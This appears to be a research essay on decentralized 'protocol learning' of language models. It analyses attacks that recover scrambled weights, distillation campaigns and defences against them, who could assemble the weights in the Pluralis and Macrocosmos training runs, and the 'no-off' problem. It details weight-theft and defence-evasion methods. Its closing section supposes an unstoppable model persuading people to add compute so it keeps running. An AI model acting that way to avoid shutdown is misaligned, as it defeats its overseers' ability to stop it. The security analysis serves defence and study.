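Merely similar text may be enough too. Liu, Giannella and Kargupta (2006), in *An Attacker's View of Distance Preserving Maps for Privacy Preserving Data Mining*, studied databases whose owners rotate the records before publishing them. The attacker had no original records, only others from the same population. The attacker can use these to estimate the directions along which the original records vary most, then match them to the corresponding directions in the published data. This gives the rotation, except that each direction could point either way. With 50 sample records against a database of 1,000 records with two columns, the recovered data almost matched the originals.

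Liu and colleagues tried every combination of signs, which is possible for the 12 columns of their largest test but not for a width of 2,048. An attacker on a pipeline could probably determine each sign separately by checking whether the average activation is positive or negative. Directions with nearly equal variation are a harder problem because small errors mix them up, and a wide layer may have many such directions.

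Grave and colleagues avoid this by alternating between matching the points under the current rotation and improving the rotation for those matches. They tested the method on word vectors, the lists of numbers that represent words, from pairs of separately trained models. For less common words, it found the right partner 98.5 to 100% of the time when it started from a carefully chosen rotation, but only 39 to 70% of the time from a random one. These vectors were not exact rotations of each other, which counts in an attacker's favour, but both sets described the same words, whereas two samples of different text may have no exact counterparts. *Shared Geometry As A Rosetta Stone* (2026) uses a similar alternation and shows how to add a few known pairs, which an attacker could take from shared openings.

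### Training only the bridges

The fine-tuning attack adjusted the model's weights, starting from a model that produced nonsense. An attacker who knows how the scrambling works would keep the stolen layers unchanged, insert a matrix at each boundary and train only those matrices. For the 15 boundaries between Llama 3.2 1B's 16 layers, this means learning 63 million numbers instead of about 1.2 billion. Rotation matrices have only about half as many free values. Long and colleagues did not try this, so their 60% figure applies only to the attack they tested, and a better attack could need less.

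Research on model stitching, which joins parts of different models, suggests that learning one such matrix takes little compute. *Investigating Representation Universality* (2024) cuts two language models of different sizes, connects the front of one to the back of the other with a single linear layer, and trains that layer to predict the next token. The combined models wrote fluent sentences. A thief's task should be easier, because the stolen stages come from the same model and fit exactly once the right matrix is in place.

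*Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching* (2025) trained its connecting layers for most models on 180,000 samples of 512 tokens, or about 92 million tokens. This is about 0.5% of the 20 billion tokens that Long and colleagues used to train their model of a billion weights. Even 15 times as much data would be about 7%, below the 10% that Long and colleagues consider out of reach for a coalition.

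This comparison makes the attack look easier than it is, for two reasons. Those connecting layers were trained on matching activations from both models on the same text, and each joined two models at a single point. With 15 wrong matrices in a row, the gradient that reaches each matrix passes through many layers of garbled activations, and training might stall as badly as it did when every weight could change. An attacker with recorded activations could avoid this by solving the boundaries one at a time from the front. If each stage held several layers, there would also be fewer boundaries to repair.

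### Attacks on other scrambled weights

Attackers have broken several related methods of scrambling weights. Most of these methods protect a company's private model on a customer's device. Like SLIP-SEC, they leave most of the multiplication to an untrusted processor and use a small trusted chip to correct the results. *No Privacy Left Outside* (2023) showed how to defeat ShadowNet, which adds random numbers to the weights and shuffles their order. The attacker removes the random numbers, then compares the weights with a related public model to restore the order. *Hiding Directions, Leaking Structure* (2026) broke a later scheme, ArrowCloak, which was designed to resist such comparisons.

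Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Security Boundary of Obfuscation-based On-Device LLM Protection*, developed a general attack on this family of schemes, which draw new random keys every few rounds, much as a protocol model draws new transforms. The attacker collects several scrambled versions of the same weights, lines them up, and uses the differences to work out the masks. Fine-tuning on less than 1% of the original training data then repairs the remaining errors. The resulting copies performed about as well as the private models. Changing the keys gave the attacker more information because the weights underneath stayed the same, as they do in a finished protocol model.

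The attack does not carry over to rotations. The schemes it breaks shuffle and stretch the columns of a table or add simple patterns to them, which leaves much of each column's direction visible, while a rotation mixes all the columns. The attack also relies on a public model from which the private one was derived, and a model that a network trains from scratch has no such public model. When Zhou and colleagues added new kinds of scrambling that mix columns and rows, their attack did no better than one that could only query the model. They warn that they did not adapt the attack to the new defence.

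An attacker may not need to undo the scrambling. *On the (In-)Security of the Shuffling Defense in the Transformer Secure Inference* (2026) recovers weights in the wrong order from shuffled activations, but the copy works just as well as long as neighbouring layers share the same wrong order. Similarly, an attacker who brings all the stages of a protocol model to the same point in time can leave every transform in place.

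Researchers have also attacked rotations directly, mostly in systems that try to hide a user's text from a server running a public model. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, note that shuffling schemes fail when the attacker knows both the plain and the scrambled weights, since the attacker can solve for the shuffle. Someone with two copies of a stage is in the same position. They also show that rotating a batch of activations leaves some of its statistics unchanged. To hide those statistics, they use matrices that are not rotations or mix in random rows. Using non-rotation matrices would be risky in a training run, given what stretching did to the GPT-2 models.

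The best evidence in favour of rotations comes from *Privacy from Symmetry*, by Yukhimchuk, Shulga and colleagues (2026). They rotated the weights of GPT-2 models and Llama 3.2 1B and assumed that the server knew the public weights that the hidden ones had been fine-tuned from. The server tried to find the rotation by fitting the public weights to the rotated ones, in one version combining evidence from every layer. These attacks had the right token among their top ten guesses at most 1.3% of the time, compared with more than 35% for a simple lookup without rotation.

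That protection came from the fine-tuning as much as from the rotation. Yukhimchuk and colleagues used a high learning rate to move the weights far from the public ones, and the fitting attacks became less accurate as fine-tuning went on. Before the embedding table was fine-tuned, an attacker could identify nearly every token just from the length of its embedding, which a rotation doesn't change. They add that reusing a key, or letting the server see text it already knows, could allow stronger attacks than those they tried. A protocol model that is still training has some of the same protection, because its weights change between thefts. Once training stops, two copies of a stage differ only by their transforms, so one can be fitted exactly to the other.

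## Experiments on copying a model through its outputs

Scrambling a model's weights leaves its answers the same, so it does not prevent distillation, which is training a second model (the student) on the answers of the first (the teacher).

### What a student learns from an answer

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, draws one token according to those probabilities, and repeats. A student model can learn from the drawn tokens alone, or from all the probabilities if the attacker can get them. Suppose a passage begins "Tomorrow will be" and only three words can follow.

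| Next word | Teacher's probability | Student's probability | Push from one drawn word, "sunny" | Push from the full list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sunny | 0.6 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| cloudy | 0.3 | 0.2 | −0.2 | +0.1 |
| rainy | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.2 |

When the student trains on text, its loss is −ln q, where q is the probability it gave to the drawn word. For "sunny" this is −ln 0.5, or 0.69. When it trains on the full list, its loss is the average of −ln q over all the words, weighted by the teacher's probabilities:

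0.6 × 0.69 + 0.3 × 1.61 + 0.1 × 1.20 = 1.02.

This loss reaches its minimum, 0.90, when the student's probabilities equal the teacher's.

Training pushes each word's score up or down by an amount proportional to the target minus the student's probability. When the target is a single drawn word, that word counts as the only right answer, so drawing "sunny" pushes "cloudy" down even if the student already gives "cloudy" too low a probability. Training on the teacher's full list of probabilities pushes all three words in the right direction.

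Training on sampled words changes the student in the same way, on average, as training on the full list of probabilities, but single draws are noisy. An attacker would need about 900 draws at this position to estimate the 0.1 for "rainy" with a typical error of 0.01, while one full list gives it exactly. The student also learns from similar passages, so text alone can be enough. The experiments and commercial campaigns described below relied on text.

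Contributors to a protocol model cannot avoid this leak by withholding the model's outputs, because they earn money only by selling those outputs, which buyers can then train on.

### How much a student picks up

*Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) traces attacks that copy a model through its outputs back to Tramèr and colleagues, who copied decision trees and small neural networks through paid interfaces in 2016, and to Krishna and colleagues, who copied text classifiers in 2020 partly by sending them random text. Attackers now want to copy a language model's ability to reason through hard problems.

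*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) compared distillation with reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a problem and training favours the correct ones. The main teacher was a model with 14 billion weights that had already had reinforcement learning on mathematics. Some students trained on the teacher's written solutions, and others trained on the same questions by reinforcement learning. In almost every case, reinforcement learning gave higher scores on three sets of mathematics problems. Distillation followed by reinforcement learning, tested on students with up to 3 billion weights, worked better than either method alone.

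Practice raised the chance that a student's first attempt was right, while distillation did more to raise the chance that at least one of many attempts was right. Practice after distillation therefore has more correct solutions to reinforce. Testing a copy straight after distillation, as earlier studies of defences did, will underestimate how capable the attacker's final model is.

Javaheri and colleagues then attacked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 3.6, commercial models that hide their reasoning and show users only a summary and a final answer. The researchers gave the summaries and answers to a weak model, which filled in the missing steps, and trained a student model with 3 billion weights on the result. For Claude and GPT, the student did about as well after reinforcement learning as one trained on the full hidden reasoning, which the researchers had obtained through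 a separate flaw. That flaw no longer worked on Gemini, so they could not make the same comparison. The weak model's steps did not have to match the hidden ones, as long as a student could learn from them.

These experiments cover only mathematics and small students. They also provide little evidence about how many answers an attacker needs for a model that people would pay for. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), ai.rud.is' summary of a company document, Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and produces a real improvement in coding, hacking or biology. Anthropic chose this threshold to judge its defences, so it doesn't show that 10,000 transcripts are enough.

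### What companies have recorded

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) attributes 16 million exchanges with Claude, sent through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to the Chinese companies DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of them. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, the company moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

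Seven months later, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reported 151 million exchanges by Alibaba between May and July 2026, 23 million by Moonshot in the same months, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in two weeks. For some of these figures, the report also gives the number of accounts, which allows a rough estimate of exchanges per account.

| Campaign | Exchanges | Accounts | Exchanges per account per day |
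|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, at its peak | Nearly 3 million a day | Over 3,500 | About 860 |
| Zhipu, ten days in June | 770,609 | 273 | About 280 |
| Xiaomi, 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | Over 1,500 | About 13 |
| Moonshot, relaying its own customers' requests for ten days | Almost 300,000 | 5,380 | About 6 |

Anthropic also reports that distillation gave significant improvements in its own experiments with fewer exchanges than these campaigns collected. The campaigns ranged from 400,000 to 151 million exchanges, so this sets only a very loose upper limit on the number needed.

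Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses, and the number of exchanges does not show how much of a rival's ability came from them. A joint advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns...* (2026), goes further and calls distillation the core of six companies' development strategy. But it says DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models by distilling models that include GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out months after the first release of R1. Javaheri and colleagues also note that DeepSeek's defenders rebutted earlier accusations. Still, companies probably would not run thousands of false accounts for months if the answers were of little use to them.

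### The price of an imitation

The $100 million model from the economic argument can serve again as an example. Suppose a rival buys 16 million answers, as many as Anthropic counted in February, at 2,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens. (The answer length and the price are assumptions.)

1. The rival buys 32 billion tokens, which cost $480,000.
2. The student is a published model with 70 billion weights. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, so one pass over the answers takes 1.3 × 10²² operations.
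3. A machine with eight B200 processors, running at a quarter of its peak speed, needs about 830 hours for this. At Cruz's price of about $50 an hour, that is $41,000.
4. The total is $521,000. Divided by $100 million, it gives an excludability ratio, the cost of a copy relative to the cost of training, of about 0.005.

| Answers bought | Tokens per answer | Fees | Student training | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
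| 10,000 | 2,000 | $300 | $26 | 0.000003 |
| 16 million | 2,000 | $480,000 | $41,000 | 0.005 |
| 151 million | 2,000 | $4.5 million | $390,000 | 0.05 |
| 151 million | 20,000 | $45 million | $3.9 million | 0.5 |

Reinforcement learning would add to the cost, but even if it cost a hundred times as much as the student's training in the second row, the ratio would be only about 0.05.

Long and colleagues reported a ratio of 0.6 for a thief who holds every stage of a scrambled model. The ratio for buying 16 million answers is less than a hundredth of that, and only Alibaba's volume at ten times the assumed length comes close to 0.6. But the two ratios measure different things. Long and colleagues required the repaired model to predict web text as well as a model trained from scratch, whereas a distilled student learns skills such as solving mathematics problems and may remain worse in other ways.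 The student also starts as a published model, so someone else has already paid for most of its training. If the rival had to train a comparable model first, the ratio could well exceed 0.6.

The price of a set of answers does not rise with the cost of training the teacher, so distillation saves the most money when the teacher was expensive to train. At the same rental price, the computing power to train Pluralis-8B would cost about $95,000, so it would not make sense to spend $480,000 on answers to imitate it. But a network would probably charge far less for answers from such a small model. At 10 cents per million tokens, the same answers would cost $3,200.

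### When strangers serve the model

A customer usually sees only the tokens the model samples, but the node running the last stage computes the probability of every possible token at each position. Long and colleagues' transforms cannot hide these probabilities, because the transforms have to cancel out before the model can produce readable text. The node's owner could save the 100 most likely tokens and their probabilities in about 600 bytes per position, so a billion tokens would take about 600 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary disk.

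The owner of a last-stage node also gets the answers free. If the network keeps $5 of every $15 after the cost of serving, it has to sell 20 trillion tokens to recover the $100 million. With 30 replicas of the last stage, each node would produce about 670 billion of those tokens, 20 times as many as the rival bought in the example. The owner would pay only for the student's training, which lowers the ratio from 0.005 to 0.0004, and the network would pay the owner for producing the answers.

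Hiding the reasoning does not protect the model here, because the last stage also produces the hidden tokens. With Subspace Networks, the owners of all the other nodes could save the text too.

Middlemen who resell access to Claude already record their customers' exchanges and sell them to AI companies, and Anthropic names the Chinese company SenseTime as a buyer. In a network of strangers, the people whose computers run the model could do the same. An operator could protect the model's output probabilities by keeping its last stage on a trusted machine, but would have to do so for as long as the network sold answers.

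Companies catch distillers by looking at many accounts together. Anthropic traced the February campaigns through internet addresses, request details and shared payment methods, with some help from other companies. It is also moving towards keeping data from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it can spot patterns that no single request reveals. To spot such patterns, a crowd-run network would have to give one party everybody's requests or share them among strangers. Long's single-use passes would let the network count total use of the model but not identify the users, because people could trade the passes.

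Request limits also need to be enforced across the whole network. If customers can connect through any of 100 machines, each allowing 1,000 requests a day, one customer can send 100,000 a day unless the machines compare their counts. A shared record would fix this, but an attacker could still open more accounts. Xiaomi's accounts averaged about 13 exchanges a day, and a limit low enough to stop them would also stop most programmers who use a model at work.

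### What the defences cost honest users

Hiding a model's output probabilities is easy, and commercial services already do much of this. But people then have a harder time checking how confident the model is, and an attacker can still learn from the text.

A stronger defence, antidistillation sampling, changes which tokens the teacher draws so that students learn less from its text. Javaheri and colleagues tested it on a student with half a billion weights at three strengths, which lowered the teacher's own scores by 10, 30 and 86%. Straight after distillation, the students did worse. After reinforcement learning, the students from the two milder versions had almost caught up with one taught by the unaltered teacher, and they beat a student trained only by reinforcement learning. The strongest version did lasting damage, mainly because it had made the teacher so much worse. Javaheri and colleagues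 think even a 10% loss would be too much for a company to accept. *What Does It Mean to Break a Distillation Defense?* (2026) separates the number of requests an attacker is allowed from the number of different questions, and finds that changing these assumptions can change whether antidistillation sampling appears to work.

Anthropic summarises Claude's hidden reasoning, and on its Fable 5 model it also paraphrases the model's longer remarks between steps of a task. As ai.rud.is reports, Anthropic tested these measures by training models on real transcripts. The measures clearly reduced the trained models' gains in coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed, and Anthropic calls the measures "not yet highly robust" against deliberate evasion. They also make it somewhat harder for honest users to follow how the model reached its answer.

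Refusing a whole subject can work better. Zhipu tried to copy Fable's hacking skills, gave up after Anthropic's safeguards interfered, and moved to models that its staff thought had weaker protection. But refusing also turns away security researchers with good reasons to ask, and a crowd would need to agree on who decides what to refuse.

The NSA, CISA and FBI recommend subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers. If the suspicion is wrong, an honest customer gets worse answers without knowing it. A network could also raise its price. It would have to charge about $1,875 per million tokens, 125 times the assumed price, to bring the ratio in the example up to 0.6 through fees alone.

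Watermarks are statistical patterns in a model's word choices that later show where a text came from. They don't prevent anyone from training on the text, and Javaheri and colleagues note that rewording often destroys them. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) describes a related method, a fingerprint in the model that its owner can look for in a suspected copy by asking secret questions. The paper includes a test for student models trained on 1,000 of the teacher's answers. A network without a trusted party would have trouble keeping the questions secret, and even a clear match would help only if a court or a hosting company acted on it.

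### Where an imitation falls short

Defenders of protocol models can reply that a student model is usually weaker than the teacher it imitates. This is plausible for students that are small or have had no further training. It is probably also true for skills that a computer cannot grade, such as giving good advice or judging an essay, because the reinforcement learning that improved the students in Javaheri and colleagues' experiments needs a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Knowledge of obscure facts should also be hard to copy, since a student can learn only the facts that appear in the teacher's answers.

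The reply is much weaker for mathematics and programming, where an attacker can check answers automatically and keep training the student model. Leaving a sensitive subject out of the exchanges may not protect it either. Anthropic found that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking even from exchanges that contain little about those subjects, because it learns to reason better in general.

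Contributors could also lose money to a clearly worse copy. Many customers would accept slightly poorer answers at a tenth of the price, and the copy's owner could afford to charge that little after spending half a million dollars instead of a hundred million.

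## What the public training runs show about who held the weights

Someone distilling a model works from outside the network and needs only the model's answers. Whether an insider could have taken the weights depends on who ran which machines. Pluralis and Macrocosmos have described who ran the machines, in varying detail, for the runs they have hosted since June 2025.

| Run | When | Weights | Tokens | Who ran the machines |
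|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOTA's first launch | June 2025 | 15 billion (planned) | Collapsed almost at once | Anyone who joined |
| Node0-7.5B | September 2025 | 7.5 billion | 36.6 billion | 303 participants with over 1,700 graphics cards |
| Pluralis-8B | May to June 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | Pluralis, and 176 contributors with 330 nodes |
| Orion-100B | 2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | Macrocosmos, on 48 rented cards |
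| Pluralis-13B | September 2026 | About 13 billion | 62.4 billion | An open run that Pluralis hosted |

Pluralis Research reports on its website that Pluralis-8B was trained on 531.8 billion tokens, while Avraham and colleagues report 500 billion. The run took 60,000 steps of about 8.4 million tokens each, or about 503 billion tokens in total.

### IOTA and Orion-100B

Macrocosmos opened its pipeline system, IOTA, to the public in June 2025 on Bittensor, a network that pays people in a digital token for computing power. It planned to train a model with 15 billion weights in five stages. Cruz reports that the system collapsed almost immediately, partly from overload and partly from attacks, but does not say what the attackers did. They are unlikely to have wanted the weights, which are still nearly random when a model has barely started training. The episode therefore provides evidence about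 sabotage but hardly any about copying.

Macrocosmos then spent most of a year running more than 700 experiments on a test model with 1.5 billion weights in three layers. The experiments used almost 15 trillion tokens. In spring 2026 Macrocosmos enlarged the model 67-fold within about a month. The resulting run, Orion-100B, had 16 stages with three replicas each, on 48 machines with one A100 card apiece. It trained at about 65% of the speed of cards side by side with fast links. Macrocosmos stopped it after two days to save money. The run processed 1.1 billion tokens, which took about 2% of the computation that went into Pluralis-8B, far too little to produce a useful model.

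All 48 cards were in five data centres in the United States, although Cruz describes the infrastructure as globally distributed. Macrocosmos rented every card, so one organisation controlled every copy of every stage. Orion-100B is good evidence that a model of this size can begin to learn when split into 16 pieces connected by ordinary internet links. It was not a test of whether strangers could steal the pieces, because no strangers took part, and Cruz lists untrusted contributors as a later step.

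### Node0-7.5B

Pluralis held its first large public run in September 2025. Snewin, in *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, reports that it lasted more than three weeks and had 303 active participants. They brought an average of five or six cards each, and many had connections slower than 100 megabits a second.

A newcomer downloaded its layers directly from a node that already held them. Each layer was 2.4 gigabytes, of which about 0.8 were weights and the rest optimizer statistics, and took four minutes to download on an 80-megabit connection. A participant with several GPUs in different stages could have copied several parts of the model, although how many depends on which stages Pluralis assigned them to.

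The operator also needed copies, in case it had to restart the run. Pluralis saved each stage separately, but the stages advanced at their own pace, so one could reach step 10,000 before another. Pluralis therefore matched the saved stages by clock time to recover the model as it was when it produced a given loss. Snewin adds that the company wanted to load such checkpoints into TorchTitan, a program for training in data centres, to fine-tune and test the model. This requires all the stages at once. Snewin does not report that Pluralis did this with Node0.

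### Who ran Pluralis-8B

Pluralis-8B, which ran from 14 May to 23 June 2026, is by far the best documented of these runs. Pluralis trained the model alone for the first 5,000 steps, with eight nodes in each stage, and then opened the five middle stages to the public.

| Stage | Layers | Pluralis's nodes | Contributors' nodes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 6, plus the embeddings | 8 | None |
| Each of the five middle stages | 4 | 4 | About 12 |
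| Last | 6, plus the output layer | 16 | None |

When the run was at capacity, Pluralis had 44 nodes and the contributors had about 60. Pluralis's public dashboard put its share of the pooled computing power at 92% on 19 May, around the time of the public opening, and that share fell as contributors arrived. In Avraham and colleagues' figures for steps 20,000 to 30,000, the first and last stages alone account for 30% of the computing power. If Pluralis's nodes in the middle stages were about as powerful as the contributors' cards, its total share was still nearly half.

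Some contributors used hardware other than a home gaming computer. Pluralis admitted consumer graphics cards and one data-centre card, the L40S, which had become the most common model by late June. Pluralis' *Agora Client* gives beginners step-by-step instructions for renting a suitable card from an online marketplace, and an attacker could have followed them too.

The training succeeded, with the loss falling to 2.41. The loss stayed close to that of a reference run on a data-centre cluster, although the reference covered only 27,000 of the 60,000 steps. The reference run used the same compression, so the comparison measures the effect of unreliable machines but not the effect of compression. The system processed about 170,000 tokens a second as contributors joined and left, apart from two temporary drops.

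Pluralis's own machines did much to keep the run stable. In an earlier design, each node would have averaged part of the weights for its stage, but a contributor that disconnected halfway could spoil the result for everyone. In Pluralis-8B, only Pluralis's nodes did the averaging, and contributors sent them weights and received the results. The run is therefore strong evidence that strangers' graphics cards can train the middle 20 layers of a model when supported by a stable core of company machines. It did not test whether they could do so without that core, and Avraham and colleagues acknowledge that the run required specific Pluralis nodes.

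### The Authorizer

Before joining, a node applied to a service that Avraham and colleagues call the Authorizer. The Authorizer checked the machine's memory and connection, whether other nodes could reach it, and whether it was running unaltered software. It then assigned the node to a stage and issued a signed credential, which the node showed to its peers and had to renew regularly. The operator could change the admission rules during the run.

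Choosing each participant's stage was the most useful of these powers for secrecy, because an attacker could not request the stage it lacked. The identity check was weaker. Pluralis' *Contributor Join Flow* explains that the Authorizer identified people by a token from Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models. Anyone with an email address can open an account there, so false identities are easy to create.

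The software check could not prevent copying either. A contributor's machine held the stage's weights in a downloaded file, which the owner could copy without changing the program. Pluralis designed the check to protect the training from saboteurs, but that protection is incomplete, and its website lists defences against peers who join to disrupt a run as future work.

Pluralis, the operator, also ran a program called the Health Monitor that regularly read the shared directory, recorded which nodes were present, and confirmed that each was serving its assigned stage. Pluralis therefore knew which account had held which stage and when, but it could not tell whether two accounts belonged to the same person.

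### What colluding contributors could have gathered

Each of the five middle stages had about 907 million weights, according to Pluralis' *Memory & Communication*. Together they had 4.5 billion, or 53% of the model. Contributors never received the other 47%, so no group of them could have collected the whole model, however many nodes it ran.

Collecting the 53% would have been easy. The Authorizer gave each new node a link to a recent snapshot of its assigned stage in Pluralis's cloud storage, and the download took a few minutes. The node then had to absorb averaged weights for 400 steps, or more than six hours, before it could do any work, but someone who only wanted a copy could leave after the download. The link covered only the assigned stage, but if the storage also allowed downloads of the other stages' files, one node could have fetched all five.

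If storage were strict and placements random, a coalition would need 11.4 placements on average to receive all five middle stages. It would have a 52% chance of receiving them all after ten placements and a 94% chance after twenty. At the median wait of 5.8 hours, one node could make 11.4 placements in under three days.

Some contributors may have received all five middle stages without trying, just by reconnecting. Of the 208 admitted clients, 102 joined once, so the other 106 shared the remaining 593 admissions, or between five and six each on average. A client placed at random five times has a 4% chance of receiving every middle stage, and one placed six times has a 12% chance. At those rates, between four and twelve clients would have received all five. The real number may be lower, because a returning node may often have gone back to the vacancy it had left. Pluralis could count these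 clients from the Health Monitor's database, but Avraham and colleagues do not report the number.

One owner could also have held several stages at once. The Authorizer let people run several graphics cards under one account, and Avraham and colleagues describe no rule that kept an owner's nodes in one stage. The 330 nodes belonged to 176 operators, an average of nearly two each.

Combining copies from different weeks would have been of limited use, because the weights kept changing. Pluralis had planned for the learning rate to fall over 154,900 steps, but it stopped the run at 60,000, when the rate was still about 63% of its peak. The most useful copies are therefore those from the last day. About 62 contributor nodes were still connected when the run ended, roughly 12 in each middle stage. If each owner independently had a 10% chance of keeping the files, there is a 19% chance that at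 least one copy of every middle stage was saved. With a 20% chance each, it is 70%.

To turn these copies into a working model, a coalition would still have had to train replacements for the first and last stages. If that took as many tokens as the original run, renting the computing power would have cost roughly $36,000 at the price used for distillation. The coalition could have gathered training examples during the original run. A contributor's node handled about 80 passages of 4,096 tokens a minute, or about 470 million tokens a day. Nodes sent activations as 51 numbers per token, so a node next to the first stage could have recorded a day of that stage's output in about 96 gigabytes.

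Participants had little reason to steal the weights. Anyone can download finished models of about the same size for free, while Pluralis-8B had completed less than 40% of its planned steps. So even if nobody stole the middle stages, that is weak evidence of how a network would fare against a determined coalition once its model was valuable.

### What Pluralis could assemble

Pluralis was in a much better position to collect all the weights than any coalition of contributors, because its own nodes held all seven stages throughout the run. Long and colleagues' arguments that the weights stay secret assume that a coalition controls far fewer nodes than the run has places, but Pluralis ran about 42% of the nodes and had a guaranteed place in every stage.

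Pluralis's nodes also saved checkpoints to cloud storage every 500 steps, about 120 over the run. The checkpoints covered more than the stages that contributors joined. To measure how far replicas drifted apart, Avraham and colleagues compared snapshots of the first stage on the same 500-step schedule, and they plotted the changes in its embedding table separately. At four bytes per weight, a full set of seven stages is about 34 gigabytes, small enough for a memory stick. Pluralis also wrote the code that fits the stages together.

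Pluralis also received weights through the averaging. Every 20 steps, each contributor's node sent 5% of its weights to Pluralis's nodes in the same stage, with a different 5% each time. After 400 steps, or about six and a half hours, Pluralis had received the weights for the contributor's entire stage.

The storage account held the whole model, so anyone who broke into it or already had access as an employee could have copied the model without running a node. The odds that a coalition collects every stage do not include this risk, and splitting the model into more stages would not reduce it.

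Pluralis held every stage of the model, on separate machines that it controlled, although Avraham and colleagues write in their summary that "no single party ever possesses the full weights". They explain that a worker holds weights for only one stage, and that a trainer, which knows the whole pipeline, holds none. Their claim is accurate for each program, each machine and any contributor with one node, but not for Pluralis as an organisation. In the same sentence of the summary, they write that each participant holds only one stage, which is also untrue of any contributor whose cards were assigned to different stages.

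Pluralis may never have combined the seven stages, but contributors had to trust it not to, just as users of an ordinary closed model have to trust the company that trained it. Protocol learning is meant to make that trust unnecessary, and this run did not achieve that.

### Transforms, benchmarks and releases

Pluralis-8B did not use the transforms that Long and colleagues designed to prevent shards from different times from being combined. Avraham and colleagues mention them only as an extension of the basic method. The run used AdamW, which keeps a record of squared gradients that a node cannot convert when the weights are rotated.

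Changing the optimizer would not have been enough, because other parts of Agora also rely on weights staying in the same form. Newcomers loaded snapshots that were up to eight hours old. If the transforms changed every 30 seconds, as in Long and colleagues' tests, a snapshot would be up to 960 changes behind the live stage. The network could send newcomers the missed transforms, but a newcomer could combine them into the bridge matrices that the method is supposed to hide. It could instead let newcomers download the live weights from their peers, as Node0 did, though this would add traffic to the peers' connections.

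Weight averaging has the same problem. A round ran in the background while the nodes trained, and could take up to five training steps, or nearly five minutes. By the time it finished, the weights would have gone through about ten more transforms, and the node would have to convert the averages before using them. Engineers may be able to solve these problems, but no run in the table has combined transforms with strangers joining and leaving, and the tests of transforms on single machines could not have uncovered these problems.

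Avraham and colleagues report neither a release of the weights nor any scores on standard tests, and judge the run by its training loss. They say the public dashboard was designed to display test scores during training, but in May its section for them was still empty. Publishing scores would not prove that anyone had assembled the model, because a trainer can send test questions through the pipeline in the same way as training text and read the answers at the end. Loading checkpoints into TorchTitan, as Snewin described for Node0, does require the whole set of weights.

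### Who saw the activations

In Pluralis-8B, a trainer relayed each batch from stage to stage and kept the activations from every boundary until the gradients had come back. About 745 trainers were active at a time, and Pluralis's dashboard listed them all as Pluralis's own. The company's programs therefore handled every activation and gradient that passed between stages. A contributor saw only the activations and gradients entering and leaving its own stage, for the batches it processed, and the text that Subspace Networks require every node to have.

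Pluralis-13B, in September 2026, tested an arrangement without trainers, which Pluralis's *Training Architecture* describes. Nodes in the first stage take text from their assigned part of the dataset, and each node sends its activations directly to a node it picks in the next stage. The last stage computes the loss, and the gradients return along the same route. A central directory on Pluralis's servers, the Metadata Store, replaces the distributed hash table. It records each node's address, stage and progress, but handles no weights, text or activations.

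| Observer | Pluralis-8B | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Pluralis's trainers | Activations and gradients at every boundary, for every batch | No longer exist |
| Owner of a node in a middle stage | Activations and gradients entering and leaving that stage | The same, plus the addresses of nodes in the next stage |
| Central directory | Did not exist, since the nodes shared a directory among themselves | Addresses, stages and progress, but no activations |

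The change removed the only role that could watch all the boundaries, so an intruder who took over a trainer could no longer record examples for rebuilding every stage. It also gave contributors more control, because the sending node now decides where a batch goes next, instead of a trainer. Colluding contributors with altered software could pass batches to one another along a run of neighbouring stages and check that their saved copies fitted together. This would not reveal a stage that none of them held, and the Authorizer is supposed to reject altered software.

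The new routing doesn't change who holds the weights, because an operator that runs nodes in every stage can still assemble the model whether or not the activations pass through its machines. Pluralis could give up that access only by handing the first and last stages to contributors and no longer saving copies of the others. Avraham and colleagues revised their compression, which roughly halved the first stage of a test model and made it about as light as a middle stage, and they suggest that contributors could run it. Pluralis would then be less essential to the run, but a coalition could collect the first stage as easily as the middle ones and would lack only the last.

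## Arguments about auditing, stopping and recalling a model nobody holds

Pluralis could have stopped the Pluralis-8B training run at any time, because every batch had to pass through the first and last stages, which ran only on its own machines. If contributors had held every stage and no company had decided who could join, nobody could have stopped it. Long calls this the no-off problem and considers it the greatest long-term risk of protocol learning.

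When a company runs a model, a few people can cut the power or disconnect the data centre. A model held by a crowd keeps running as long as enough nodes stay online to cover every stage. To stop it, the participants would have to leave within a short time and give up their income, and newcomers would have to decline to replace them. Long worries most about a model that can influence people and whose safety training has failed or whose makers intended harm. Such a model could persuade people to add more computers to the network, even if it weren't self-aware.

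Long still argues that protocol learning makes advanced AI safer overall. No public run has yet produced a protocol model that customers depend on or that anyone has needed to stop, so the arguments on both sides are untested.

### The case that shared control is safer

Long's claim that public data and code let users rule out hidden tampering is too strong. Users can see from published data what a model was trained on, but not everything it learned. Long also expects some participants to send false gradients to change a model's behaviour, and those gradients would not appear in any dataset. Someone would have to test or examine the finished model to find the damage, and hidden weights make examining it harder.

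Long's argument about fine-tuning is better. Anyone who downloads a model's weights can train away its safeguards in private and share the result. If no one can obtain the weights, any change has to go through the network, and many participants have to agree to it. There is also no single file for a thief to steal. Both benefits disappear if a coalition copies the model. Long also notes that Petals users can alter a model's behaviour by attaching adapters, and a protocol model that let customers attach private ones would bring private fine-tuning back. Shared governance doesn't guarantee caution, since the participants could vote to remove a safeguard that was driving customers away.

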